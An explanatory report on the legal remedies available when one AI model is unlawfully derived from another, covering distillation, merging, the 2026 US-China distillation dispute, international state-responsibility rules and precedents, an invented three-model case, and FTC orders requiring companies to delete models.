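# Remedies for unlawfully derived AI models, and how to verify that weights were deleted

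## What has to be decided after a finding of unlawful derivation

An AI model is physically a file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone who has them can run, change or copy the model. Copying a leading model costs almost nothing, even though training it is very expensive, which is one reason governments have begun to control access to the most capable models.

Such controls can fail. A firm in one state may build its own model (the derivative) from another state's controlled model (the source model). Suppose a tribunal or another competent body has found the derivation unlawful and held the firm's home state answerable for it. That state is the responsible state, and the one whose right it breached is the injured state. Somebody now has to decide whether the firm must destroy the derivative or only stop selling it, how much money the responsible state owes, and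 what the injured state may do on its own if the responsible state refuses to comply. If the order is to delete, somebody also has to work out how to check that the firm has done so, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a file has been deleted or just moved.

### How one model comes from another

The files are small relative to their value. In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI released a model built on one with 750 billion parameters (roughly, weights), and it has designed a successor with about 3 trillion, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the 750-billion-parameter model takes up 1.5 terabytes (TB) and the successor would take up about 6 TB. Either would fit on one ordinary hard drive. There is also rarely just one file, because developers save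 the weights at intervals during training so that they don't lose the whole run in a crash. Each saved copy, called a checkpoint, is itself a model, though a less finished one.

The simplest way to make a derivative is fine-tuning, which means training the source model's weights further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. This changes many of the weights slightly, and most of the derivative's ability still comes from the original training.

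Compression makes the file smaller, either by storing each weight with fewer bits or by dropping weights that matter little. Going from 16 bits per weight to 4 cuts a 1 TB model to 250 GB. A search for identical files would miss the compressed version, even though all of it comes from the source model.

Merging combines the weights of two models with the same layout, most simply by averaging them number by number. An equal merge of a source model M with another model L is (M + L)/2, so anyone who also has L can double the merge, subtract L and get M back, apart from rounding errors. If L is a public model, holding the merge is about as good as holding M, even though M makes up only half of the average.

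Unlike these methods, distillation does not need the source model's weights. A developer with an ordinary customer account can send questions to the source model, collect the answers and train another model on them. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, carried in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), found many examples. In one, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University picked about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with a second OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to further train an Alibaba model. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, notes that the term "distillation" now also covers looser practices, such as using the stronger model to judge the weaker one's attempts during training. Distillation transfers the source model's behaviour in the areas the questions covered,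 without copying any of its weights.

Sources disagree about how much of a model's behaviour distillation transfers. AsiaOne reports that it can preserve selected skills but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones, while two people who know the Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several. Sokhansanj offers evidence against the official's view. Anthropic, the American developer of Claude, counted only 150,000 exchanges between Claude and the Chinese firm DeepSeek, against 13 million for its competitor MiniMax, yet DeepSeek's models are among China's strongest. In support of the official's view, an anonymous source told The Business Times that Z.AI's next flagship was delayed partly because American safeguards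 against distillation had improved. Neither fact does much to resolve the disagreement, because DeepSeek may have drawn on other companies' models, and a delay shows that a developer was relying on distillation but not how much it would have contributed to the finished model's ability.

If 5% of a model's training text came from another model, the share of its ability that came from that model could be far smaller than 5%, or larger if those passages taught it to work through hard problems. Courts have faced a related difficulty in copyright, where they disagree about whether a trained model contains copies of what it learned from. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) contrasts a decision that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics with an English ruling that Stability AI's image model was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's pictures.

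### Who can make the finding, and what each body can order

A treaty may create its own body to hear complaints. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that would limit AI training worldwide, gives a detailed example. Under its Article XI, an Executive Council that finds a violation may require extra monitoring or restrictions on AI activities, require the state to give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend that other parties take protective actions, which in the draft can go as far as sabotage and military strikes. Deleting weights is not on the list, but the list is open-ended, so the Council could perhaps order deletion anyway. A more basic problem is that the Council would start with two members, the United States and China, and would act only by consensus, so either could block a finding against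 itself. The draft's model here is the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose organs can recommend sanctions in serious cases and bring them before the UN General Assembly and Security Council.

The International Court of Justice hears disputes only between states, and only when both have consented, often through a clause in the treaty at issue. It can declare that a state has breached an obligation, order it to stop and award reparation. It has no authority over private firms. Arbitration between states also requires consent, but the states define the arbitrators' powers, so two governments that foresaw the problem could expressly authorize a panel to order deletion and send technical experts to observe it.

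A domestic court or regulator, by contrast, can directly command a firm within its reach and fine it for disobedience, but it generally cannot give orders to a foreign government or send officers into a foreign data centre. The bodies that can bind the responsible state therefore have no direct control over the disk, which only that state's own authorities can control.

Four terms describe what may follow, whichever international body rules. Cessation is the duty to stop an ongoing wrongful act. Reparation is the duty to repair the injury, for instance by restoring the earlier situation (restitution) or paying for the loss (compensation). A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that an injured state may lawfully take to induce the responsible state to comply. Retorsion is an unfriendly act, such as cancelling a state visit, that breaches no legal obligation.

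### The law today

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) identifies the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024, as the only binding international treaty on AI. The convention does not yet appear to be in force. The Dutch Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists 21 signatories, of which only the European Union has ratified, and no date of entry into force. The signatories include the United States but not China. The convention concerns the effects of AI systems on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It creates no duties aimed specifically at general-purpose models and does not address who may build a model from someone else's.

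A replacement is not close either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes international proposals for controlling the computing power behind AI as still at the conceptual or early negotiation stage. The draft superintelligence treaty is detailed, but it limits training by the amount of computation used. It sets a lower ceiling for further training of an existing model, regardless of whose model it is. Presidents Trump and Xi reached two agreements on AI in 2026, neither of which sets a rule on derivation. In September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and in November they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

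National controls do exist. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. It lifted the restrictions on June 30 after a national security review, according to Miller (2026) in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Someone who evades American export rules breaks American law, but that does not by itself give the United States a claim against another state, which owes it only what treaties and general international law require.

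Predicting what an interstate tribunal would do about a derivative therefore requires reasoning from the general rules of state responsibility and from precedents in other fields. That reasoning can be fairly firm about principles, but it is much less certain about matters like checkpoints and merges, which the people who made those rules did not have in mind.

### The 2026 distillation dispute

The closest thing to a real case is a dispute between the United States and China. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, of having more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In September, three US agencies made a broader, official accusation: the FBI, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency, CISA. Their joint advisory,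 *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to the agencies, these firms had extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from American models since at least late 2024, partly through a grey market of resellers that hid users' identities, and distillation was the core of their strategy.

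Legally, the volume matters less than how the agencies described the Chinese government's role and which rules they accused the firms of breaking. NSA, CISA and FBI wrote that the firms acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". This is a much weaker claim than saying the government directed them, though awareness would matter a great deal if China had a treaty duty to prevent the conduct. The rules were the American companies' terms of use, which are private contracts. The agencies also accepted that distillation itself is a legitimate and useful technique. None of this amounts to a claim that China breached an obligation it owed to the United States.

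China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), it called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and described distillation as "a normal technical and commercial issue" that Washington was politicising. A spokesperson added that some American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, and that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acted against Chinese firms on this pretext. "Countermeasures" here has its everyday sense. In law, a step is a countermeasure rather than retorsion only if it would otherwise breach an obligation. Chen and Li (2026) objected in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run Global Times, that the agencies had provided no evidence.

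In private the two sides had been slightly closer. When US officials raised the matter in Chengdu in July, their Chinese counterparts defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it amounted to intellectual property theft, a US official told Reuters, as AsiaOne reported. They made no concrete commitments, and much would depend on what counts as theft.

### Whether distillation is unlawful at all

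Sokhansanj argues that distillation is not theft, because the distiller never breaks into the developer's systems or takes the weights. Copyright does not help the developer, because distillation copies no code and, under American law, an AI system cannot be the author of its answers. Patent law does not fit either. Trade secret law requires secrecy, but the developer gives the model's answers to anyone with an account. Breaking the terms of service is a breach of contract, but if every such breach counted as theft, there would be no limit to what "theft" could mean.

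Sokhansanj does think that distillers may break the law in how they gain access to a provider's model. A firm that returns under false names after the provider has cut it off could be liable under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking statute. This concession is significant for remedies but limited, because if the unlawful act was using false accounts, it is not obvious that the model trained on the answers must be deleted.

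Tishler (2026) makes the opposing case in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, arguing that a model's weights comfortably qualify as a trade secret and that, on one theory, the distiller takes the sum of what the model has learned, which its owner chose to offer only through controlled access. *Compulife v. Newman* is a precedent for misappropriation by way of public information. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million insurance quotes from a public website in four days. A US appeals court accepted that each quote was public, but held that taking them on a scale no human could manage might still be improper. The usual defence would be reverse engineering, the right to take apart a product and learn how it works. But according to the blog legallayer, in *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, that right belongs to someone who owns the product outright,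 not to a customer who accepted terms and then broke them.

Sokhansanj also considers *Compulife* but, unlike Tishler, reads it as a case about a proprietary database and copied code. Tishler seems to be right about the means, since 24,000 fake accounts look much more like the bot in that case than like a customer. Sokhansanj has the stronger argument about what was taken. The quotes were pieces of the database, so collecting enough of them rebuilt part of it, but a model's answers are not pieces of its weights, and collecting more of them does not in practice recover the weights. As of May 2026, Tishler knew of no published decision directly on point, so the question is still open in the United States.

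Whether the law should forbid distillation is a separate question, and there are economic arguments on both sides. *What Can Firms Do in the Face of Model Distillation?* (2026) models a competitor who saves on data costs by distilling and can then undercut the original developer, but it finds that users may gain from better models on the market. Two states can settle the question between themselves by treaty, regardless of how their courts treat trade secrets.

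### A hypothetical case

The following case is invented. States A and B have a treaty that requires each to prevent the unlicensed derivation of listed models. The treaty counts training on a listed model's outputs as derivation. M, a listed model from state A, has 1 TB of weights. A firm in B has made three derivatives of M without a licence, and a competent tribunal has found B in breach for failing to prevent this.

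| Model | How the firm made it | What it has of M | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-1 | Fine-tuned a copy of M | Practically everything, slightly adjusted | The firm |
| M-2 | Merged M equally with L, a lawful model | Everything, for anyone who also has L | The firm |
| M-3 | Trained a model on text of which 5% came from M's outputs | No weights, and an unknown share of its behaviour | The public: the firm released it openly, and users downloaded it 40,000 times |

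B is the responsible state, but it has never held any of these files. Whatever the tribunal orders, B will have to carry it out through its own law, against a firm that was not a party to the case.

M-3 is the awkward case because it has the weakest link to M and by far the widest spread. Many of the people who downloaded it live in neither A nor B and did not know where 5% of its training text came from. Similarly, American trade secret law applies to someone who "knew or had reason to know" of the wrong, and Tishler says it is unclear when that standard would cover a start-up that builds on an openly released model and only later learns that its maker had distilled it. The 40,000 figure is also not a count of copies, because some users will have deleted theirs within the week and others will have passed theirs on, fine-tuned them or uploaded them elsewhere.

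## When an international tribunal can order deletion

State A will want the tribunal to make state B destroy all three derivatives. No general rule of international law mentions deleting a model, so A must base its claim on the rules about what any state owes after it breaks an obligation. The standard text is *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts and arbitrators rely on them heavily. They are default rules, which states can replace by writing their own list of remedies into a treaty. Suppose that A and B did not.

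Article 30, which requires cessation, and Article 35, which requires restitution, could each support an order to delete. The two often overlap, as when a state frees a hostage, but with model weights the difference could decide the case. Under Article 35, B can escape restitution if the burden would be out of all proportion to the benefit. The International Law Commission says explicitly that no such limit applies to cessation, so if keeping the weights is a continuing breach, it would not help B to show that deletion would ruin the firm.

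### Whether keeping the weights is a continuing breach

In 1990, the arbitrators in the Rainbow Warrior case said a tribunal can order cessation only if the wrongful act is continuing and the rule it breaks is still in force. France had promised New Zealand to keep two French agents on the Pacific island of Hao for three years, but failed to return them after they left. The three years had ended by the time the arbitrators ruled, so they found nothing left to cease. Likewise, if the treaty lists M for a fixed period that ends before judgment, A can no longer rely on Article 30, however clear the breach was.

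The other condition is harder to apply. Article 14 distinguishes a continuing act from a completed act whose effects continue. Occupying an embassy is a continuing act. Expropriating a factory by legal process is complete once ownership passes, even though the former owner stays poorer for years. But when Greece took land without formally expropriating it, the European Court of Human Rights treated the taking as a continuing breach. M-1 resembles both. The fine-tuning run is finished, like a formal expropriation, but the firm still has the file and may be using it every day, like an occupied building.

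According to the International Law Commission, how long a breach lasts depends on what the state promised. B promised to prevent something, and under Article 14 the breach of a duty to prevent an event lasts as long as the event does. The Commission's example is the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which fumes from a Canadian smelter drifted into the United States and the breach lasted as long as the pollution. But if the duty was only to prevent the event from happening at all, the breach ends once the event has happened. The Commission's example here is a duty to keep certain information from being published, which may serve no purpose once the information is out.

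The treaty between A and B requires each state to prevent "unlicensed derivation", and in ordinary language a derivation ends when the training does. B can therefore argue that M-1's presence on the firm's disk is an effect of a past breach rather than a continuing one. A can reply that nobody would forbid making a model without also wanting to prevent its possession. B seems to have the better argument on the wording, and if a tribunal accepted it, any power to order deletion would have to come from Article 35.

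A tribunal could still use Article 30 to order B to stop the firm from making more derivatives of M-1, because the article also covers a series of breaches that is likely to continue. The same article allows for guarantees of non-repetition "if circumstances so require", but the Commission regards these as rather exceptional. In the LaGrand case, about foreign prisoners whom American officials had not told of their right to consular help, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) accepted the United States' own commitment to do better. A might argue that deletion is the only real guarantee, because a firm that holds M-1 can make a new derivative whenever it likes, but the Commission's view and LaGrand weaken that argument.

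States still drafting a treaty can avoid this argument by forbidding firms to keep or run an unlicensed derivative, as well as to make one. Each day a firm stored the derivative would then be part of the breach.

### The limits on restitution

If the breach is over, A has to show that deletion would restore the earlier situation. The International Law Commission defined that situation narrowly, as the facts as they stood before the wrongful act, and rejected a wider definition, the situation that would exist today if the act had never happened. This helps A, because the tribunal only has to establish that the firm had no M-1 before it took M. Under the wider definition, B could argue that the firm would have trained a comparable model by now anyway, and the tribunal would have to guess whether that was true.

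The first limit is that restitution must not be "materially impossible". B can use this defence if something has been permanently lost or destroyed, but not because of legal or practical difficulties, even if overcoming them takes special effort. The rights of third parties sometimes support the defence too. In the Forests of Central Rhodopia arbitration, the tribunal refused to order the return of forests partly because third parties had since acquired rights in them. The Commission adds that much depends on whether the third parties acted in good faith and without knowing of the claim.

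The second limit concerns burden. The tribunal has to weigh the burden of restitution against "the benefit deriving from restitution instead of compensation", so it counts only the benefit that deletion would give A beyond that of a payment.

Suppose that deleting M-1 would waste $50 million of the firm's work, and that A's developer lost $30 million in licence fees. If A cares only about the fees, B can pay them, and also deleting M-1 would cost the firm $50 million for almost no further benefit. Now suppose that A controls M because it is very good at finding unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. A payment would not reduce that danger, so deletion would have a large benefit over money.

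A state that controls a model for security reasons therefore has a much stronger claim to deletion than one protecting its developer's income. The International Law Commission also favours the injured state wherever the balance is unclear, and holds that the balance always favours that state if going without restitution would endanger its political independence or economic stability.

Restitution and cessation also differ in who can give up the claim. An injured state may usually choose money in place of restitution, but it has less freedom to waive cessation if the duty is also owed to others. Under Article 48 of the *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 2001), any party to a treaty that protects a collective interest may demand that a breach stop. If ten states had joined the treaty to keep dangerous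 models from spreading, and the treaty forbade keeping derivatives, A could not sell B the right to let the firm keep M-1.

### Whether deletion restores anything

An obvious objection to treating deletion as restitution is that A gets nothing back. Restitution usually means returning something that was taken, such as a ship, a prisoner or a painting. A never lost M. M's developer has had the weights all along and will have the same weights after the firm deletes M-1.

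A did lose control over who else has the weights, and restitution is broad enough to cover that loss. The International Law Commission says restitution includes "any action that needs to be taken" to restore the earlier situation, such as repealing a law or annulling a decree, neither of which involves handing anything over to the injured state.

The clearest judicial example is *Arrest Warrant of 11 April 2000* (2002), in which the International Court of Justice ruled on a Belgian warrant for Abdulaye Yerodia Ndombasi, then foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The Court held by thirteen votes to three that Belgium had violated the minister's immunity by issuing the warrant and circulating it abroad, and by ten votes to six that Belgium must cancel it "by means of its own choosing". According to the International Crimes Database's summary, the Court considered its finding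 of a breach to be a remedy for the moral injury, but held that Belgium also had to re-establish the situation that would have existed without the illegal act. Cancelling the warrant removed something Belgium should not have created, without transferring anything to the Congo.

Yerodia had left office by the time of the judgment, which is why the second vote was closer. Van den Wyngaert, the judge Belgium had appointed for the case, wrote in dissent that the warrant could not infringe a minister's immunity "today", since Yerodia was now an ordinary citizen, and that the Court was therefore wrong to order its cancellation. The majority's approach helps A. If a state may have to undo the product of a wrongful act even when that product arguably no longer breaks any rule, A does not have to prove that M-1 breaches the treaty while it is stored on a disk.

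The analogy is limited because the weights file will still run whatever B annuls. Belgium could end the warrant with a legal act because a warrant exists only through the law of the state that issued it.

The Court was less willing to order a state to reverse a wrongful act in the Pulp Mills case of 2010. Uruguay had authorised a large pulp mill on the river it shares with Argentina without first informing the two countries' joint river commission, as their treaty required. Argentina wanted the mill dismantled. The Court found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to inform and negotiate, but not its substantive duties, such as preventing pollution. It held that dismantling the mill was not an appropriate remedy for the procedural breaches, and that its finding against Uruguay was sufficient satisfaction for Argentina.

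B will cite Pulp Mills and call the missing licence a formality. Whether that argument works depends on when the treaty lets A refuse a licence. If A may refuse for any reason, an unlicensed derivative is what the treaty exists to prevent, and Pulp Mills is irrelevant. If A must license every applicant that meets certain safety conditions, and the firm met them but never applied, B's argument is strong. The International Law Commission warns that restitution of this kind should not leave the injured state better off than if the other side had performed its obligation, and the firm would have been entitled to its model if it had applied.

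### Interim orders

Interstate cases take years, and a tribunal may find a breach long before it settles the remedy. In the meantime, a firm that expects to lose M-1 has a strong incentive to copy it. A can ask for an interim order, which binds the parties. The ICJ calls such orders provisional measures.

The ICJ's test has four parts. The Court must appear, at first sight, to have jurisdiction. The rights the applicant claims must be at least plausible. The requested measures must be linked to those rights. There must also be a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to those rights before the Court's final decision.

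The closest precedent for weights is *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), in which the International Court of Justice applied this test to papers and electronic data. In December 2013 Australian intelligence officers searched the Canberra office of a lawyer advising Timor-Leste and took documents about an arbitration between the two countries over the Timor Sea. Timor-Leste sued for the return of the documents. It also wanted Australia to "destroy beyond recovery" every copy it held and ensure the destruction of any copy it had passed on. While the case was pending, Timor-Leste asked that Australia hand the documents to the Court, list every copy within five days, list everyone who had learned of the contents, and destroy the copies immediately.

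In response, Australia's Attorney-General promised in writing that nobody would use the material in the arbitration, in negotiations over the Timor Sea or in the case before the Court. The International Court of Justice presumed that Australia would keep this promise, but noted that it still allowed national security uses, including prosecutions, and that the contents might reach other people once officials had read the documents for that purpose. The Court voted twelve to four to order Australia to keep the documents, the data and any copies under seal, and by the same vote barred any use of the contents to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. It voted fifteen to one to bar Australia from interfering with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers.

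The Court did not order any destruction, and it gave no specific reason beyond its general power to choose different measures from those requested. The reason was probably that interim orders are meant to preserve the rights of both sides until judgment. Destroying the copies would have granted part of Timor-Leste's final claim before the Court had ruled on it. A seal protected Timor-Leste almost as well, and the Court could lift it later.

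The International Court of Justice never ruled on the final claim. Australia offered in March 2015 to return the material, and the Court's order of April 2015 authorised the return of everything, still sealed and including any copies, under the supervision of a representative of Timor-Leste. The handover took place on 12 May. Timor-Leste then dropped the case, describing the return as "implicit recognition" that Australia had violated its rights. The Court's closing order of June 2015 records both this description and Australia's reply that nobody should draw any such implication. Four days before that reply, the Australian Government said in a media release, *Timor-Leste* (2015), that it acknowledged no violation.

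A state has asked the ICJ to order the destruction of unlawfully held data, but the Court did not rule on the request. In its orders in the case, the Court relied on good faith, a supervised handover and a letter from the two governments confirming the handover. The orders included no way to look for copies that Australia might have left out of the sealed material.

### What the engineers learned

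A second objection to deletion is that the firm's engineers will remember what they learned from M. The International Court of Justice's 2014 reasoning is also relevant here, because the Court accepted that it "might not be possible to revert to the status quo ante" after someone has read confidential material.

Deleting M-1 would come closer to restoring the earlier situation than destroying the copies of Timor-Leste's documents would have done once somebody had read them. A lawyer who reads the other side's strategy memo for an hour has learned nearly everything of value in it, so shredding the memo afterwards achieves little. Nobody can memorise a terabyte of weights. Engineers who have worked with M may remember how its designers arranged its layers, which kinds of fine-tuning it responded to and what it could do, and some of this would save them time on their next model. But they could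 not rebuild M from what they remember without a training run of their own.

Loss that restitution cannot repair does not defeat the claim. B owes restitution "to the extent that" it is possible, so a tribunal can order partial restitution and award compensation for the rest.

### Deleting the evidence

The model that A wants destroyed is also evidence. Even after a finding of unlawful derivation, the parties may need M-1 to work out how much of its value came from M, which affects compensation. Inspectors may need it to recognise further copies. If the losing side later discovers new facts and asks the tribunal to reopen the judgment, the weights may be the only way to test those facts.

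If B has the firm delete everything immediately, all of this evidence is lost, which might benefit the firm. If the firm keeps the files until every argument is over, it can go on using them for years. Recording a hash of each file before deleting it would partly solve this problem. A hash is a short string of characters computed from the file's contents. It can identify an exact copy, and nobody can run a model from it. But changing a single weight changes the whole hash, so an expert can't use it to recognise M-1 after another round of fine-tuning or to judge how closely M-1 resembles M. Somebody has to keep the weights for those purposes.

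The 2014 order suggests that the tribunal would first order B to have the weights sealed, then allow experts to make the comparisons they need, and order deletion once no open question depends on the files. A would have little trouble meeting the test for a sealing order. The harm is irreparable because nobody can recall a model after a public upload, and the risk looks imminent because the firm has already published M-3.

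An order to seal model weights would have to be stricter than the one in the Timor-Leste case, where the International Court of Justice left the material with Australia although Timor-Leste had asked for it to go to The Hague. Copying a file doesn't leave a mark on the original the way opening a sealed box of papers usually leaves a trace. It would be better to encrypt one copy, give the key to a neutral party and wipe the firm's machines, which raises questions of escrow and timing.

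If the treaty forbids keeping any derivative, the sealed copy would prolong the breach. A can solve this by consenting to the copy, because under Article 20 a state's valid consent removes the wrongfulness of an act towards that state.

### From the state to the firm

The order binds B, which must then use its own law to compel the firm to comply. Under Article 32, a state may not use its own law as an excuse for failing to stop or repair a breach. If no court or ministry in B has the power to make a company destroy a model, B has to create that power, perhaps by passing a statute. Such a law would have some precedent, since regulators in some countries already order companies to delete models. If B's constitution protects the firm's property, B may have to pay the firm for what it destroys, but that is a matter between B and the firm.

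B can't reduce what it owes on the ground that the firm derived the model, either. A state that fails to prevent someone else's act can be liable for all of the damage. The International Law Commission notes that in the Corfu Channel case, Albania had to pay in full for damage to British warships from mines it had not laid, because it had failed to warn of them.

Tribunals vary in how closely they direct a state's performance. The ICJ ordered Belgium to cancel the arrest warrant "by means of its own choosing", and it used similar words in LaGrand. The Trail Smelter arbitrators, by contrast, laid down measures for the smelter to adopt. The looser approach works for a warrant because anyone can check afterwards whether it is still in force. But an order that B ensure the deletion of M-1 "by means of its own choosing" would let B merely ask the firm to delete it and pass on the firm's answer.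 A should therefore ask for a detailed order, which it is more likely to get from arbitrators whom the two states have expressly empowered to give one.

### M-1, M-2 and M-3

M-1 is the easiest of the three. Almost everything in it came from M, and the firm has the only known copies, so deletion is possible. The firm would lose its fine-tuning, but it could repeat that on a lawful model if it still has its own data. B's best argument against deletion would be that something important now depends on M-1, such as a hospital system with no ready replacement. Even then, a tribunal could give B time to replace the model before deleting it, so the burden would rarely be out of all proportion to the benefit.

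B will argue that half of M-2 is lawful and that deleting the model punishes the firm for that half too. But the firm already has L in a separate file, so it would lose none of its lawful weights. It would lose the combination, which may perform better than L alone, but that improvement came from M. B's argument would be stronger if the firm had kept training M-2 after the merge, since that later work exists nowhere else. But anyone with L can recover M from the merge, so deleting M-2 is nearly as beneficial as deleting M-1, and the tribunal should order it.

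M-3's breach, by contrast, looks complete, because users have downloaded the model 40,000 times and the situation resembles the Commission's example of information that is already public. An order to delete it would therefore have to rest on restitution. Full restitution is impossible because B has no authority over users in other countries and no list of who they are. Many of them also downloaded M-3 in good faith before any finding against it, which counts in their favour, but this would not help someone who downloads it after the judgment.

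Partial restitution is still possible in principle. B could make the firm delete its own copies of M-3, but the firm, like anyone else, could download the model again. As long as other copies are available, deletion would gain A almost nothing and would burden the firm so little that B could not honestly plead disproportion. That would change if A also asked B to stop the firm from using M-3 in any form, because the firm would then lose a model for which 95% of the training text had nothing to do with M, in order to remove an influence that nobody has measured.

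A tribunal would probably refuse to go that far. It could order B to have the firm take down its download page and publish a notice of the finding, much as Belgium had to inform the authorities that had received its warrant. The notice would at least prevent later users from claiming they did not know of the finding. A would have to accept compensation for the copies already in circulation.

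## Which models and files a deletion order should cover

An order to delete only M-1 would leave the firm with its copy of M, every checkpoint from the fine-tuning run and any compressed version it had saved under another name. The drafter therefore has to list the files the order covers and decide how much M must have contributed to a model before the firm has to delete it. No international tribunal appears to have done either. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has ordered companies to delete models since 2019, and its orders are the best examples available to a drafter in state B.

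### The Federal Trade Commission's orders

The orders come from privacy cases. The FTC's *Final Order* (2019) was against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data to build ad-targeting tools. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* (2021) settled a case against Everalbum, which had allegedly misled users of its photo app while training face recognition software on their pictures. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, settled in 2022 over data that its Kurbo app had collected from children. The law firm Wiley quoted the settlement's terms in *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022).

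Ring, which makes home security cameras, agreed to the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) after the agency accused it of mishandling customers' videos. The FTC also brought a case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over a face recognition system that wrongly flagged shoppers as criminals. Skadden's *Proposed FTC Order Suggests Blueprint for AI Adoption* (2024) and the FTC's announcement describe the terms of the proposed Rite Aid order.

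| Company | Derived models covered | Time to delete | Proof demanded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | "Algorithms or equations" that originated "in whole or in part" from the data | 10 days | Sworn statement within 30 days |
| Everalbum (2021) | Models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with users' biometric data | 90 days | Sworn statement, with details of anything kept for legal reasons |
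| WW/Kurbo (2022) | Models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with the children's data | 90 days | Sworn statement |
| Ring (2023) | Models "identified or reasonably identifiable" as developed "in whole or in part" from staff review of older recordings | 90 days, unless technically infeasible | Sworn statement; the chief executive must swear to any infeasibility and explain it |
| Rite Aid (2023) | Models or algorithms derived "in whole or in part" from customers' images | 45 days | Yearly certification of compliance by the chief executive |

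The phrase "in whole or in part" appears in all five orders. Read literally, it covers a model if a single unlawful photo went into its training. Ring's order is the mildest, because it covers only models that Ring can reasonably identify and excuses Ring from deletions that are technically infeasible. State A should resist both concessions. The first would benefit a firm that kept poor training records. The second presumably refers to models built so deeply into other products that removing them would break something, since a company can always delete a file it holds. That difficulty is a reason to allow more time rather than to excuse deletion.

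Two of the orders also deal with recipients outside the company. Within ten days, Cambridge Analytica had to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone with whom it had shared the data or anything made from it. Rite Aid had 60 days to notify third parties that had received its images. According to Kaminski (*AI Disgorgement or AI Recalls*, Jotwell, 2025), Rite Aid also had to instruct them to delete any models they had trained on the images. Neither company could force a recipient to obey, but authorities can use a list of names to decide whom to pursue next.

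A sworn statement works by making one person criminally liable for a lie, so it is of little use if nobody is left to sign it. Cambridge Analytica filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never responded to the FTC's complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. The FTC was better placed with Alexander Nix, the company's chief executive, and Aleksandr Kogan, who developed the Facebook app, because both settled separately. The FTC's opinion in the case notes that both men had to destroy algorithms derived from the data. B's order should likewise name the firm's officers and lead engineers, so that the duty survives if the firm is wound up. B would also have to make a false statement a crime under its own law and be willing to prosecute a company whose success it may have welcomed.

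The FTC kept some ways to check compliance. It can require further sworn reports from Everalbum with ten days' notice, inspect records, interview staff who agree to it, and pose as a customer. Cambridge Analytica had to hand over computer equipment and passwords, but only for material about its role and assets. Neither order provides for a technical test of whether a model has been deleted.

The orders are weak legal precedent because four of the five were settlements and nobody contested the fifth, against Cambridge Analytica. Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, pointed out in 2022 that the FTC can often obtain by settlement what a court might not grant. It is also unclear how much the companies deleted. According to commentary on JD Supra, there was no indication of which algorithms, if any, the clause in the WW case covered.

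The FTC has also become less keen on ordering deletion. In March 2026 Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures". He added that all options remained open, but "the remedy needs to actually solve the problem". Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, reported the remarks and noted that the FTC's settlement with the dating companies OkCupid and Match, released the same day, required no deletion. The agency's $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data did not require deletion either.

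### Whether any trace should be enough

Wilf-Townsend (2025) gives the fullest criticism of the FTC's wording in *The Deletion Remedy*, calling it a "no bad bytes" rule. Shakespeare's complete works come to about 1.18 million tokens, while OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion. If including Shakespeare had been unlawful, the FTC's wording would require OpenAI to destroy the whole model over 0.000009% of its training text. One unlawfully included 500-word blog post would have the same effect. Anyone with a small claim could then threaten a company's main asset and demand a settlement far larger than the harm.

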